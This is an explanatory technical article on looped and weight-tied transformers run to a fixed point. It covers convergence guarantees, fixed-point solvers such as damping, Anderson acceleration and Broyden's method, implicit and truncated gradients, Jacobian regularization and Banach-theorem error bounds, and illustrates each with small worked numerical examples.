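# Running transformer updates to a fixed point instead of stacking layers: which guarantees convergence gives

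## Stacked layers, repeated layers and fixed points

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. It splits its input into tokens, such as words, word fragments or cells of a puzzle grid, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then updates all the vectors together in a series of steps called layers. Usually each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and runs once. A model with 24 layers therefore performs 24 updates on every input, easy or hard, and computes its answer from the vectors the last layer produces.

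Some models instead apply one layer, or a short group of layers, repeatedly to its own output. In the purest version, the model repeats this until the vectors stop changing, then computes the answer from the settled vectors. This gets more computation out of the same weights and allows hard inputs to take more steps than easy ones. Settling sometimes means that the computation has finished its work, but how often it does depends on what "settled" means and on what one wants guaranteed.

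### Inside one layer

A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot products of one token's query with every token's key give a set of scores, which the softmax function turns into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a query. In a language model, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The feed-forward sublayer then transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position.

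Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, y = x + sublayer(x), and this addition is the residual connection. A normalization step, which rescales a vector to a standard size, keeps the numbers manageable. Designers mostly put it in one of two places:

- post-norm, after the addition: y = norm(x + sublayer(x))
- pre-norm, before the sublayer: y = x + sublayer(norm(x))

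The original 2017 transformer used post-norm. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-norm is the standard today because post-norm models tended to suffer from exploding gradients, training signals that grow out of control as they pass back through the layers. The choice between the two strongly affects whether a repeated layer can settle at all.

### A stack and a loop

Let z be the state, meaning the full set of token vectors at one point in the computation, and let x be the input. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) compares stacked and repeated layers. A fixed-depth stack computes zᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(zᵢ, x) for i = 0, 1, …, L−1, with a different function fᵢ for each of its L layers. A looped transformer computes zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, x), applying the same block f with the same weights on every pass. The block may be one layer or several. Feeding x into every pass is called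 input injection; some looped models leave it out and use the input only as the starting state.

Most working looped models repeat only their middle layers. The American lab Thinking Machines released one on 20 November 2026, and its announcement, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), describes middle layers that run three times for every token. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that 12 of the 24 layers loop, so 24 layers' worth of weights give an effective depth of 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer applications. The Chinese lab Z.ai's GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, runs a block of its layers twice, as Maier (2026) describes in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. Both labs chose the number of passes in advance, so each model, like a stack, finishes after a known number of steps, whatever the input and whether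 or not the state has settled.

Sharing weights restricts a network less than one might expect. Bai and colleagues point out that a weight-tied network can represent any deep network of the same depth, with a linear increase in width. One way is to divide the wider state into L slices, one for each original layer, and compute each slice from the one before it on every pass. After L passes all the slices hold their correct values and further passes change nothing, so any stack can be written, in a slightly contrived way, as a loop that reaches a fixed point after L passes. The evidence that loops work well without the extra width is empirical. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 on synthetic problems such as addition, in which a k-layer transformer looped L times nearly matched a stack of kL layers and did much better than a stack of k layers.

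The idea of repeating a block is almost as old as the transformer. In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues repeated a single block and added a trained halting mechanism, which Alex Graves had devised for recurrent networks in 2016. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) writes out their update, which is the post-norm layer with the same weights at every step, plus a signal that marks the step number. Because this signal makes each pass a slightly different function, strictly speaking no single equation defines a settled state. In 2019, Bai and colleagues removed the step count with their deep equilibrium model, which defines its output as the settled state and finds it with a root-finding solver. Interest returned in 2025, with small puzzle-solving networks and looped language models such as Huginn and Ouro. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (June 2026), Movahedi and colleagues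 explicitly ran a looped transformer as a search for a settled state. Commercial models followed within months. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had looped part of GPT-6 Astra and that the company's researchers described the use as limited. Inkling 2 Mini and GLM-5.4 came out in November.

### Fixed points, attractors and cycles

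A fixed point of the block is a state z∗ that the block maps to itself, so z∗ = f(z∗, x). *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) includes a small proposition that once the loop reaches a fixed point, skipping any number of later passes leaves the output unchanged.

A network whose state is a single number can show what else can happen. Each pass replaces the state z with tanh(wz + x), where w is the weight, x is the input, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The table shows four runs.

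| Pass | w = 0.5, x = 1, start 0 | w = 0.5, x = 1, start −5 | w = 2, x = 0, start 0.01 | w = −2, x = 0, start 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.762 | −0.905 | 0.020 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.499 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.848 | 0.080 | −0.080 |
| 4 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.306 | −0.306 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
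| 8 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 11 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.957 | −0.957 |
| 12 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.957 |

With w = 0.5 and x = 1, the state settles near 0.895 from any start. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so the slope of the whole update is never more than 0.5, and each pass at least halves the distance between any two states. Such an update is called a contraction, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it converges to a single fixed point. From a start at 0, halving the error on each pass guarantees an error below 0.001 after ten passes. The actual run needs four, because near 0.895 the slope is only about 0.1 and each pass removes about nine tenths of the remaining error.

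With w = 2 and x = 0 there are three fixed points, at 0 and near 0.957 and −0.957. At 0 the slope is 2, so any small departure doubles on each pass, and the run that starts at 0.01 moves away from 0. At the outer two the slope is about 0.17, so small departures shrink. These two are attractors, meaning that nearby states move toward them. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that end there. Every positive start is in the basin of 0.957, every negative start is in the basin of −0.957, and only a start at exactly 0 stays at 0.

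With w = −2 and x = 0, the only fixed point is 0, since tanh(−2z) has the opposite sign to z whenever z is not 0. The slope there is −2, so small deviations from 0 roughly double and change sign with each pass, and the state ends up in a cycle of length two, alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. It reaches 0 only if it starts there. If each pass instead moves the state only halfway to its new value, the run settles at 0. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a step of size β turns a slope λ into 1 − β + βλ. For λ = −2 and β = 0.5, the new slope is −0.5, so small deviations shrink. The block alone determines the fixed points, but convergence also depends on the iteration method.

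For a state of many numbers, the slope's role is filled by the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output number with respect to every number in the state. Its spectral radius is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the spectral radius is below 1 at a fixed point, nearby states converge to that point, though some distances may grow for a few passes before they shrink. The test applies only near the fixed point. Both attractors in the w = 2 network pass it easily, so passing it doesn't rule out another attractor or starting states that end up there.

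A state made of many numbers can also fail to settle in ways that are harder to show with a single number. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a toy model much like the one above, but with eight numbers in the state and a random matrix, scaled by a gain, in place of w. The state settles when the gain is 0.25 or less and wanders without settling when it is 0.30 or more.

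Normalization also matters in real transformers. A post-norm block outputs vectors of bounded size, which Bai and colleagues cite as one reason the transformer suits their method. A pre-norm block only adds to its state, so without input injection the state can settle only if the sublayers' additions sum to exactly zero. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* that the vectors grew without limit in randomly initialized 12-layer loops of this kind. The word "cycle" also has a second, harmless sense. When a block contains several layers and the state after the whole block has settled, the states between the layers have settled too, each at its own fixed point. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory, in which the vectors still move from layer to layer but follow the same closed path on every pass. In the w = −2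 network, by contrast, the output of the whole block keeps changing.

### Telling whether a state has settled

The residual is the size of the change that one more pass would make, the norm of f(z, x) − z. It is zero at a fixed point, and it can be computed while the model is running, when the fixed point is still unknown and the distance to it can't be measured. This residual is unrelated to residual connections. Many models divide it by the size of the state and stop when the result falls below a threshold.

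A small residual does not guarantee that a run has nearly converged. In the w = 2 network the state 0.01 has a residual of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 would end the run at once, beside a fixed point that repels and far from both attractors. A small residual can also mislead when convergence is slow. With w = 1 and x = 0, a run that starts at 1 moves toward 0, but after 100 passes it is still about 0.12 away, although its residual has dropped to about 0.0006. Daulbaev and colleagues note that a state with a small residual can still be far from the fixed point when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian lies close to one. The relative change can shrink even when the state is not converging. If a pre-norm loop adds the same vector on every pass, the state keeps growing, yet after 100 passes the relative change is one per cent and falling. Blayney and colleagues saw a version of this in their growing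 vectors, whose direction seemed to stabilize only because each addition had become small by comparison.

In a language model, the residual can be measured for each token or averaged over the whole text. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measures the relative change separately for each token in the looped model Huginn, with a threshold of 2%. Tokens in the same text settle at different depths, and later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. An average over the whole text can therefore hide a few tokens that are still changing.

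### What a guarantee might cover

Saying that a looped model "comes with a convergence guarantee" can mean any of nine things, and the one-number network is enough to show the differences between most of them.

- A fixed point exists. This is the cheapest guarantee to get. Brouwer's theorem provides it for any continuous update that maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, and Daulbaev and colleagues note that a state confined to the range from −1 to 1 by tanh qualifies whatever the weights. All the examples above have one.
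- The fixed point is unique. This fails for w = 2 and holds for w = −2.
- Iteration reaches it. For w = −2 plain repetition does not, although the fixed point exists and is unique.
- Iteration reaches it at a known rate. With w = 0.5 the error at least halves on every pass. With w = 1 and x = 0 the run does converge, but no fixed percentage of the error disappears per pass.
- The end state is the same from any start, a property that researchers call path independence. With w = 2 the sign of the starting state decides the answer.
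- The answer changes little when the input does. Take w = 2 again and start at 0. An input of 0.01 sends the state to the positive attractor and an input of −0.01 sends it to the negative one, so a change of 0.02 in the input moves the answer by about 1.9. With w = 0.5, the same change around x = 1 moves the answer by roughly 0.004.
- The answer is correct. The equation z∗ = f(z∗, x) contains no reference to the right answer; only training connects the two. In the Sudoku experiments of *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), strong input injection gave the loop a single fixed point, reached within a few steps, which no longer solved the puzzle. Daulbaev and colleagues' own model settled on a stable but wrong grid for a few puzzles.
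- The model can compute something that a stack cannot. A stack of L layers does the same amount of work on a puzzle that needs ten deductions and on one that needs ten thousand, while a loop can carry on. What it gains by carrying on, and what it gives up by having to come to rest, is a question about which functions the model can express. A proof that it converges does not answer it.
- The running time has a bound. A stack always ends after its L layers. A loop that waits for a small residual may wait for ever, as with w = −2, where the residual stays at about 1.9. Builders therefore add a cap on the number of passes (Daulbaev and colleagues allowed 35,000 on Sudoku). The cap restores the certainty of an ending, but a run that ends at the cap has returned whatever state it happened to be in.

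## Computing the fixed point and training through it

Running a model that takes its answer from a fixed point requires finding that point, and training it requires the point's derivative with respect to the weights. The deep equilibrium model (DEQ) of Bai and colleagues separates these two computations. Any root-finding method can find the fixed point, and the gradient formula uses only the solution, so training doesn't have to store the solver's intermediate steps and uses little memory. However, the gradient has some error whenever the solver stops short of the fixed point, and much of the later work is about how large this error is and whether it matters.

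### Four ways of reaching the state

Let g(z) = f(z, x) − z, whose norm is the residual. Finding a fixed point means finding a zero of g.

Plain iteration, zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, x), is the loop itself. It stores nothing except the current state.

Damped iteration uses the update zₖ₊₁ = η f(zₖ, x) + (1 − η) zₖ, with η between 0 and 1, which moves only part of the way from zₖ to f(zₖ, x). The fixed points stay the same, because the two terms add up to z when f(z, x) = z. In the w = −2 network, where plain iteration ends in a cycle, damping changes the slope at the fixed point from −2 to 1 − η − 2η = 1 − 3η, which lies between −1 and 1 for any η below 2/3. Away from 0, the damped slope lies between 1 − 3η and 1 − η, so for these values of η the update is a contraction and the iteration converges to 0 from any starting point.

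When the iteration doesn't oscillate, damping only slows convergence. At η = 0.5, a slope of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 24 passes instead of 10. Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2026), in *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention*, iterate just the attention step inside each layer and set η to 0.8. Damping changes a Lipschitz constant L below 1 into ηL + 1 − η, which is larger than L (0.5 becomes 0.6), although they write that it is smaller. In their tests, scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, varied by only about 0.2 points between η = 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

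Anderson acceleration computes each new state from the last few. It chooses weights a₁, …, aₘ that add up to 1 and make the combined change Σ aᵢ g(zᵢ) as small as possible, then uses them to combine the block's outputs: zₖ₊₁ = Σ aᵢ f(zᵢ, x). Some weights can be negative, so the new state can lie well outside the range of the old ones. *TorchDEQ* (Geng and Kolter, 2023), a software library for these models, gives a version that adds a damping factor.

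Broyden's method is a cheap form of Newton's method, which treats g as a straight line near the current state and jumps to where the line crosses zero. That jump needs the inverse of g's Jacobian, and for a transformer the matrix is hopelessly large. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, used a language model whose state has about 110,000 numbers per text, which makes 12 billion matrix entries. Broyden's method keeps an estimate B of the inverse instead and steps to zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − B g(zₖ). The estimate starts at −I, so the first step is the same as in plain iteration. After each step, with Δz the move just made and Δg the resulting change in g, the estimate becomes

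B + (Δz − BΔg)(ΔzᵀB) / (ΔzᵀBΔg).

The new B maps Δg exactly to Δz, so it matches the changes observed in the last step. Each correction is stored as two vectors instead of a matrix.

For a single number, Broyden's method and Anderson acceleration with two remembered states coincide. Both draw a line through the last two values of g and jump to its zero. These are the runs for w = −2 from a start at 0.5:

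| Block evaluations | Plain | Damped, η = 0.5 | Anderson or Broyden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.762 | −0.131 | −0.762 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.062 | −0.043 |
| 3 | −0.949 | −0.031 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.956 | 0.015 | −0.00002 |

The faster solvers can also reach a different fixed point than plain iteration. With w = 2, x = 0 and a start at 0.01, plain iteration converges to the attractor at 0.957. Broyden's method moves to 0.020, then to about −0.00002, and converges to 0, the fixed point that plain iteration moves away from. Bai and colleagues described a DEQ's output as independent of the solver, which is true only if the block has a single fixed point. If it has several, the solver helps determine the output and is effectively part of the model.

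Every practical solver stops when the error falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a cap on iterations. Geng and Kolter's sample settings are a tolerance of 0.01 and a cap of 20. Mathur and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.0001 for language and a cap of 100, and they freeze each token separately once it passes the test. Their median text takes 5 iterations, and one in a hundred takes more than 14. Their test compares successive damped states, so the change it measures is η times the true residual. This understates the residual slightly when η is 0.8, but by a factor of 20 when η is 0.05.

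### Damping in general, and a halting rule built on it

Movahedi and colleagues state the general version of the w = −2 result in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* and present it as a special case of classical theory. If every eigenvalue λ of the Jacobian at a fixed point has a real part below 1, then there is a step size η₀ such that damped iteration with any η below η₀ converges to that fixed point from nearby states.

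The reason is short. Damping turns λ into 1 − η(1 − λ), whose absolute value is below 1 exactly when

η < 2(1 − Re λ) / |1 − λ|².

For λ = −2 this gives 2/3 again. If the real part of λ is above 1, no positive η works. In the w = 2 network, the slope at 0 becomes 1 + η, so the iteration moves away from 0 however small the step is.

The theorem gives no value for η₀, which can be inconveniently small. With a pair of eigenvalues 0.9 ± i, which makes the state spiral, convergence requires η below 0.2. Even at the best setting, near 0.1, the error shrinks by half a per cent per pass, so halving it takes about 140 passes. The theorem also applies only to states already near the fixed point and does not establish whether a run ever gets that close.

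Nobody knows the eigenvalues while a model is running, so Movahedi and colleagues' Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) finds a workable η by trial. Each pass goes as follows:

1. Compute f(z, x) and the residual r, which is the largest absolute entry of f(z, x) − z divided by the largest absolute entry of f(z, x).
2. Move the state to η f(z, x) + (1 − η) z.
3. If r is the smallest residual so far, record it. If P passes go by without a new minimum and r is still above the tolerance, multiply η by a constant γ below 1.
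4. Stop when r falls below the tolerance, or when η has become too small to matter.

On the w = −2 network with η starting at 1 and γ = 0.9, the fourth cut brings η to 0.656, the first value that works. Step 1 measures the full change the block would make, before η scales it down, so cutting η cannot by itself make a run appear to have converged.

A run that ends because η became tiny has not converged, but the model still computes an answer from its final state. The tolerance is also loose, at 0.1 in the tests of how well FPRM adapts its depth to each input. A larger γ allows more passes before η becomes tiny, and accuracy rises with γ, while the patience P makes little difference. The stopping rule saves layer applications on easy inputs but does not yet save time, because the existing code keeps halted inputs in the batch until the slowest one finishes.

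### The gradient of a settled state

Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss ℓ, the number that measures how wrong the output is. Let θ stand for the weights, and differentiate both sides of z∗ = f(z∗, x) with respect to θ. The left side gives dz∗/dθ. The right side depends on θ directly and also through z∗, so it gives ∂f/∂θ + J dz∗/dθ, where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. Collecting the terms gives (I − J) dz∗/dθ = ∂f/∂θ, and therefore

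dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z∗) (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ.

This is implicit differentiation. It needs I − J to be invertible, which means that no eigenvalue of J may equal 1.

If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse (I − J)⁻¹ equals the Neumann series I + J + J² + …, which adds up a weight's effects over all passes. The term I gives the effect of the weight in the last pass, J gives its effect in the pass before that, after one more application of the block, and so on back through infinitely many passes. In the network with w = 0.5 and x = 1, the fixed point is 0.895, J is about 0.099 and ∂f/∂w is about 0.178. The derivative of the fixed point with respect to w is therefore 0.178/(1 − 0.099), or about 0.197.

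In practice, a model computes the row vector u = ∂ℓ/∂z∗ (I − J)⁻¹ without forming the inverse, by solving the linear fixed-point equation u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z∗. Automatic differentiation computes the product uJ with about as much computation as one backward pass through the block. The eigenvalues are the same as in the forward problem, so when the forward iteration converges slowly, the backward solve does too. *On Training Implicit Models* (Geng, Zhang et al., 2021) reports that earlier models needed over 30 Broyden iterations in the backward pass.

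Ordinary backpropagation keeps every intermediate state, because the derivative of each pass depends on the state it started from. The implicit formula needs only the final state, the input and the weights, so a run of a thousand passes uses as much memory as a run of ten. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% in 2019. This constant memory use does not include the solver's own storage. Broyden's method keeps two vectors per step, and Anderson acceleration keeps several past states. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the model also needs this storage at inference, while a stack of layers does not.

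A second run to a fixed point can also replace the backward solve. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) run their network to a fixed point, nudge the output slightly towards the right answer, run the network to a new fixed point, and estimate the gradient from the difference between the two. They prove that this approximates the implicit gradient of an equivalent DEQ. The computation is local to each part of the network, which they argue makes it better suited to physical hardware.

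### Cheaper gradients

The alternatives to a full implicit solve differ mainly in how much of the Neumann series they keep.

Backpropagation through every loop gives the exact derivative of the model's output, whether or not the loops converged, but its memory use grows with the number of loops. Geng and Kolter's library can recompute the intermediate states instead of storing them, which keeps memory constant but makes training take about 1.5 times as long. Truncated backpropagation goes through only the last k loops and treats the state before them as a constant. The one-step gradient is the case k = 1, which amounts to replacing (I − J)⁻¹ with I.

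The phantom gradient of Geng and colleagues comes in two forms. One runs k more damped passes from the state the solver returned and backpropagates through them. The other sums the first k terms of the Neumann series for the damped update at the fixed point, without running the passes. The two forms give the same gradient at an exact fixed point.

When the state is a single number that has fully converged, backpropagation through the last k loops recovers a fraction 1 − Jᵏ of the exact gradient. The phantom gradient recovers a fraction 1 − (1 − η + ηJ)ᵏ, with the damped slope 1 − η + ηJ in place of J.

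| Method | J = 0.1 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.9 | J = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.00 |
| Last 4 loops | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −15 |
| Last 8 loops | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | −255 |
| Phantom, 5 steps, η = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 1.03 |

In the first three columns, plain iteration converges and only its speed varies. In the last column, it doesn't converge, so a solver has to find the fixed point. The backward series also diverges there, so an undamped method gets worse as it keeps more terms. Damping makes the backward series converge for the same reason it makes the forward iteration converge.

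The one-step gradient is justified when convergence is fast. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) bounds its error by a quantity asymptotically proportional to the contraction factor ρ, and backpropagating through K steps replaces ρ with ρᴷ. *JFB* (2021), short for Jacobian-free backpropagation, instead justifies dropping the inverse by treating the result as a preconditioned gradient, a rescaled version of the true one. When the state is a single number and J < 1, the factor 1/(1 − J) is positive, so leaving it out changes the length of the update but not its direction.

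When the state has more than one dimension, the approximate gradient can differ from the exact one in direction as well as size. Geng and colleagues prove that replacing (I − J)⁻¹ with a matrix D gives a gradient that points in broadly the right direction if ‖D(I − J) − I‖ < 1/κ², where κ is the condition number of ∂f/∂θ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor. The one-step gradient uses D = I, so the condition becomes ‖J‖ < 1/κ². With κ = 10, the Jacobian's norm would have to be below 0.01. Few useful loops contract that strongly, so when one-step training works, it usually does so without meeting the theorem's condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

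Phantom gradients made training roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times faster in Geng and colleagues' experiments. On ImageNet image classification, accuracy rose slightly, from 75.3% to 75.7%. On WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, worsened from 24.0 to 25.7. Increasing the number of steps k makes the gradient estimate more accurate but worse conditioned, and heavier damping does the opposite.

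In October 2026, Merin published the first measurements of how much gradient truncation discards in real looped language models, covering nine models, in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* The loss is the size of the discarded part divided by the size of the full gradient. Huginn, running 32 loops, loses 90% if backpropagation covers only the last loop and 36% if it covers the last eight, the setting its developers trained with. The smallest version of Parcae, another family of looped language models, loses 18% when backpropagation covers the last eight of 16 loops. Two ordinary models that Merin converted to loop some of their layers settle within a few passes, and their last four loops contain about 98% of the gradient.

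The rule ρᵏ, where ρ is the average factor by which the backward signal shrinks per loop, came within about 20% of these measurements at moderate loop counts, but it fails in long runs. For the 370-million-parameter Parcae at 64 loops, it predicts that keeping four loops loses 68% of the gradient, while the measured loss is 46%. The signal fades slowly over the farthest loops, which raises the fitted ρ even though those loops contribute little. In Ouro, which runs only four loops, the backward signal grows towards the earlier loops, and dropping two of the four loses 81% of the final output's gradient.

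Training can lose most of the gradient with only a small increase in loss. In 600-step fine-tuning runs on Parcae, backpropagating through only one of the 32 loops raised the loss by about 0.04 nats, while training the loop at all lowered it by 0.18 compared with leaving it untrained. Merin also could not show that measuring the lost gradient predicts the increase in loss from truncation better than k alone. These models were already trained, however, and truncation may raise the loss more when pretraining from scratch.

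### What happens when the state has not settled

Everything in the table assumes that the state is at a fixed point. When plain iteration on the w = −2 network reaches its cap, the state is at 0.957 and still cycling. Because 0.957 is not a fixed point, the implicit formula gives the wrong derivative there, about 0.07 with respect to the input, while the derivative of the actual fixed point at 0 is 1/3. Full backpropagation avoids this problem, as does the unrolled phantom gradient, which is at least the exact derivative of the last k passes.

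Geng and colleagues found that this matters early in training, when the block is not yet trained well enough for the solver to get an accurate answer. Their baseline image model began with a stage of ordinary unrolled training, and without that stage its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3% and varied much more between runs. The unrolled phantom gradient made the stage unnecessary. Mathur and colleagues leave tokens that don't converge out of the backward solve, which seems harmless when they make up fewer than 0.05% of tokens. But without spectral normalization, which limits how far the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, every token reached the iteration cap and the GLUE score fell to 37.8%.

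The sharpest disagreement over the one-step gradient comes from two sets of experiments. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, train what they call Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer proposes an output and a smaller block refines it to a fixed point by Anderson acceleration. They compared the backward passes on a language model with 60 million parameters and a billion tokens of training text:

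| Backward pass | Perplexity | Training memory | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full implicit differentiation | 33.91 | 4.8× | 2.7× |
| Phantom gradient, 3 steps | 34.02 | 1.8× | 1.4× |
| One step | 34.05 | 1× | 1× |

A difference of 0.14 in perplexity is very little to set against that cost.

The other experiment, on puzzles, comes from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025), which describes a small network (HRM) with a fast and a slow module that call each other repeatedly. The paper trains HRM with the one-step gradient, which it justifies as the first term of the Neumann series at a fixed point. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau objected that nothing ensures HRM reaches a fixed point. HRM makes four evaluations, then differentiates through two more as if the state had settled. Even in the HRM paper's plots, which come from a much longer run than training used,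 the slow module's residual stays well above zero.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) does not assume that the updates have reached a fixed point. Each training step runs three rounds of seven network evaluations and backpropagates through all of the last round. TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 56.5% when trained with the one-step gradient and the same forward computation. Its gradient is still truncated because it omits the first two rounds, but it is exact for the last one.

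The two results are compatible. The Attractor language model's refinement starts close to the fixed point. The solver needs 8.4 iterations on average, and 99.7% of tokens converge. In that setting, the first term of the series should account for most of the gradient. The proposing transformer also does most of the predicting, so a crude gradient for the small refining block may do little harm. TRM has neither advantage, and it learns from about a thousand puzzles. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad switched to the phantom gradient for their own puzzle models because they judged the one-step gradient too crude with so little data. The evidence for that choice is weaker than for their language result, because Movahedi and colleagues reached only 71.4% on Sudoku when they tried to reproduce the reported 91.4%.

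One-step training thus looks safe when the loop converges quickly and something else does much of the computation, but it looks like a poor choice when the loop has to do the reasoning and has not converged.

### Why the solver needs more and more iterations

A DEQ usually becomes harder to solve as training improves it. In 2021 Bai and colleagues reported that the number of block evaluations needed to reach the same tolerance grows throughout training, and can more than triple by the end, even in models whose design guarantees convergence. They attribute this to training pushing the model towards a deeper computation. A contraction with factor c multiplies the influence of the state k passes ago by at most cᵏ, so a block can make use of many passes only if c is close to 1. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 10 passes at c = 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and nearly 700 at 0.99. The loss rewards the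 deeper computation and does not penalize the extra passes.

With a cap on iterations, this problem reinforces itself. The solver reaches the cap farther from the fixed point, so the implicit formula uses a less accurate state and the gradients grow noisier. The DEQ-Transformer of 2019 needed 30 evaluations on WikiText-103. Training it with fewer made it generalize worse, and below 20 it frequently diverged. Cutting the trained model to 12 evaluations at inference raised its perplexity from 24.0 to 29.2. Switching from post-norm to pre-norm, a small design change, also made the model diverge after about 25,000 training steps.

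Jacobian regularization adds the missing charge. The quantity to control is the spectral radius of J at the fixed point, which is expensive to compute, so Bai and colleagues penalize an upper bound on it, the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of J. They don't need the entries. If ε is a vector of independent standard normal random numbers, the average of ‖εᵀJ‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm, and one product of a vector with J costs about as much as a single step of the backward solve. The training objective becomes

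ℓ + γ‖εᵀJ‖²/d,

where d is the number of entries in the state and γ sets the strength of the penalty. One random vector per input proved enough.

On WikiText-103, the penalty cut the evaluations from 30 to 12. Training time fell from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of a comparable 18-layer transformer, while perplexity worsened from 24.0 to 24.9. The pre-norm version, which had diverged without the penalty, now trained to a perplexity of 24.5 with 14 evaluations. When Geng and colleagues added their phantom gradient to the regularized pre-norm model, it reached 24.4 and trained even faster. With some extra forward steps, it matched the original 24.0.

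The penalty encourages convergence but doesn't guarantee it. A Jacobian equal to 0.9 times the identity on a state of 110,000 numbers has a spectral radius of 0.9, so the iteration converges, yet its Frobenius norm is about 300. Bai and colleagues measured the spectral radius directly on validation text and found that the penalty did keep it down, but they describe their method as easing the growing instability without removing its cause. Setting the penalty weight γ too high reduces accuracy. No penalty can push the number of passes below a certain minimum without doing damage. If a block moves information only a short distance per pass, as a small convolution does on a large image, the state needs enough passes for information to cross the input, and forcing it to settle sooner means it settles before the relevant parts of the input have been combined. Transformers suffer less from this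 limit because attention can link any two tokens in one pass.

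## When repeated updates are guaranteed to settle

A penalty on the Jacobian makes a loop more likely to settle, but a run can still cycle or wander. To rule this out, one can prove either that every pass brings any two states closer together, or that every pass lowers some quantity, usually called an energy, that cannot fall below some limit. An ordinary transformer block meets neither condition, so a guarantee requires changing the block, and all the changes tried so far reduce the range of functions it can compute.

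### The contraction theorem and its error bounds

Stefan Banach published the basic theorem in 1922. Let f map a closed set of states into itself, and suppose that some number c below 1 satisfies

‖f(u, x) − f(v, x)‖ ≤ c ‖u − v‖

for every pair of states u and v in the set. Then f has exactly one fixed point z∗ in the set, and plain iteration converges to it from every start in the set. The theorem comes with two error bounds. The first is available before the run, as soon as one knows the size of the first step:

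‖zₖ − z∗‖ ≤ cᵏ/(1 − c) × ‖z₁ − z₀‖.

The second applies at any state z during the run and uses the residual r = ‖f(z, x) − z‖:

‖z − z∗‖ ≤ r/(1 − c).

The distance from z to f(z, x) is r. The distance from f(z, x) to z∗ is at most c‖z − z∗‖, because f(z∗, x) = z∗. By the triangle inequality, the error ‖z − z∗‖ is at most r + c‖z − z∗‖, and rearranging gives the bound.

In the network with w = 0.5 and x = 1, c is 0.5. After two passes, the state is 0.881 and its residual is 0.0127, so the bound puts the fixed point within 0.025 of that state. The actual distance is 0.014.

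The residual certifies nothing unless c is known. The table shows how far away the fixed point can be when the residual is 0.001.

| c | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1 |

The constant c can't be determined from a run either. Under a contraction, each residual is at most c times the previous one, so the observed ratio gives only a lower bound on c. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, the residuals soon fall about tenfold per pass, and someone who didn't know the weights might infer that c = 0.1.

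Halting thresholds used in practice only loosely bound the distance to the fixed point. The model in *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, SFPRM, keeps every token's vector at length 1 and stops when another pass would turn no token by more than 8.1°. If each pass shrank angles to 0.9 times their previous size, this test would guarantee only that each token was within 81° of its fixed point.

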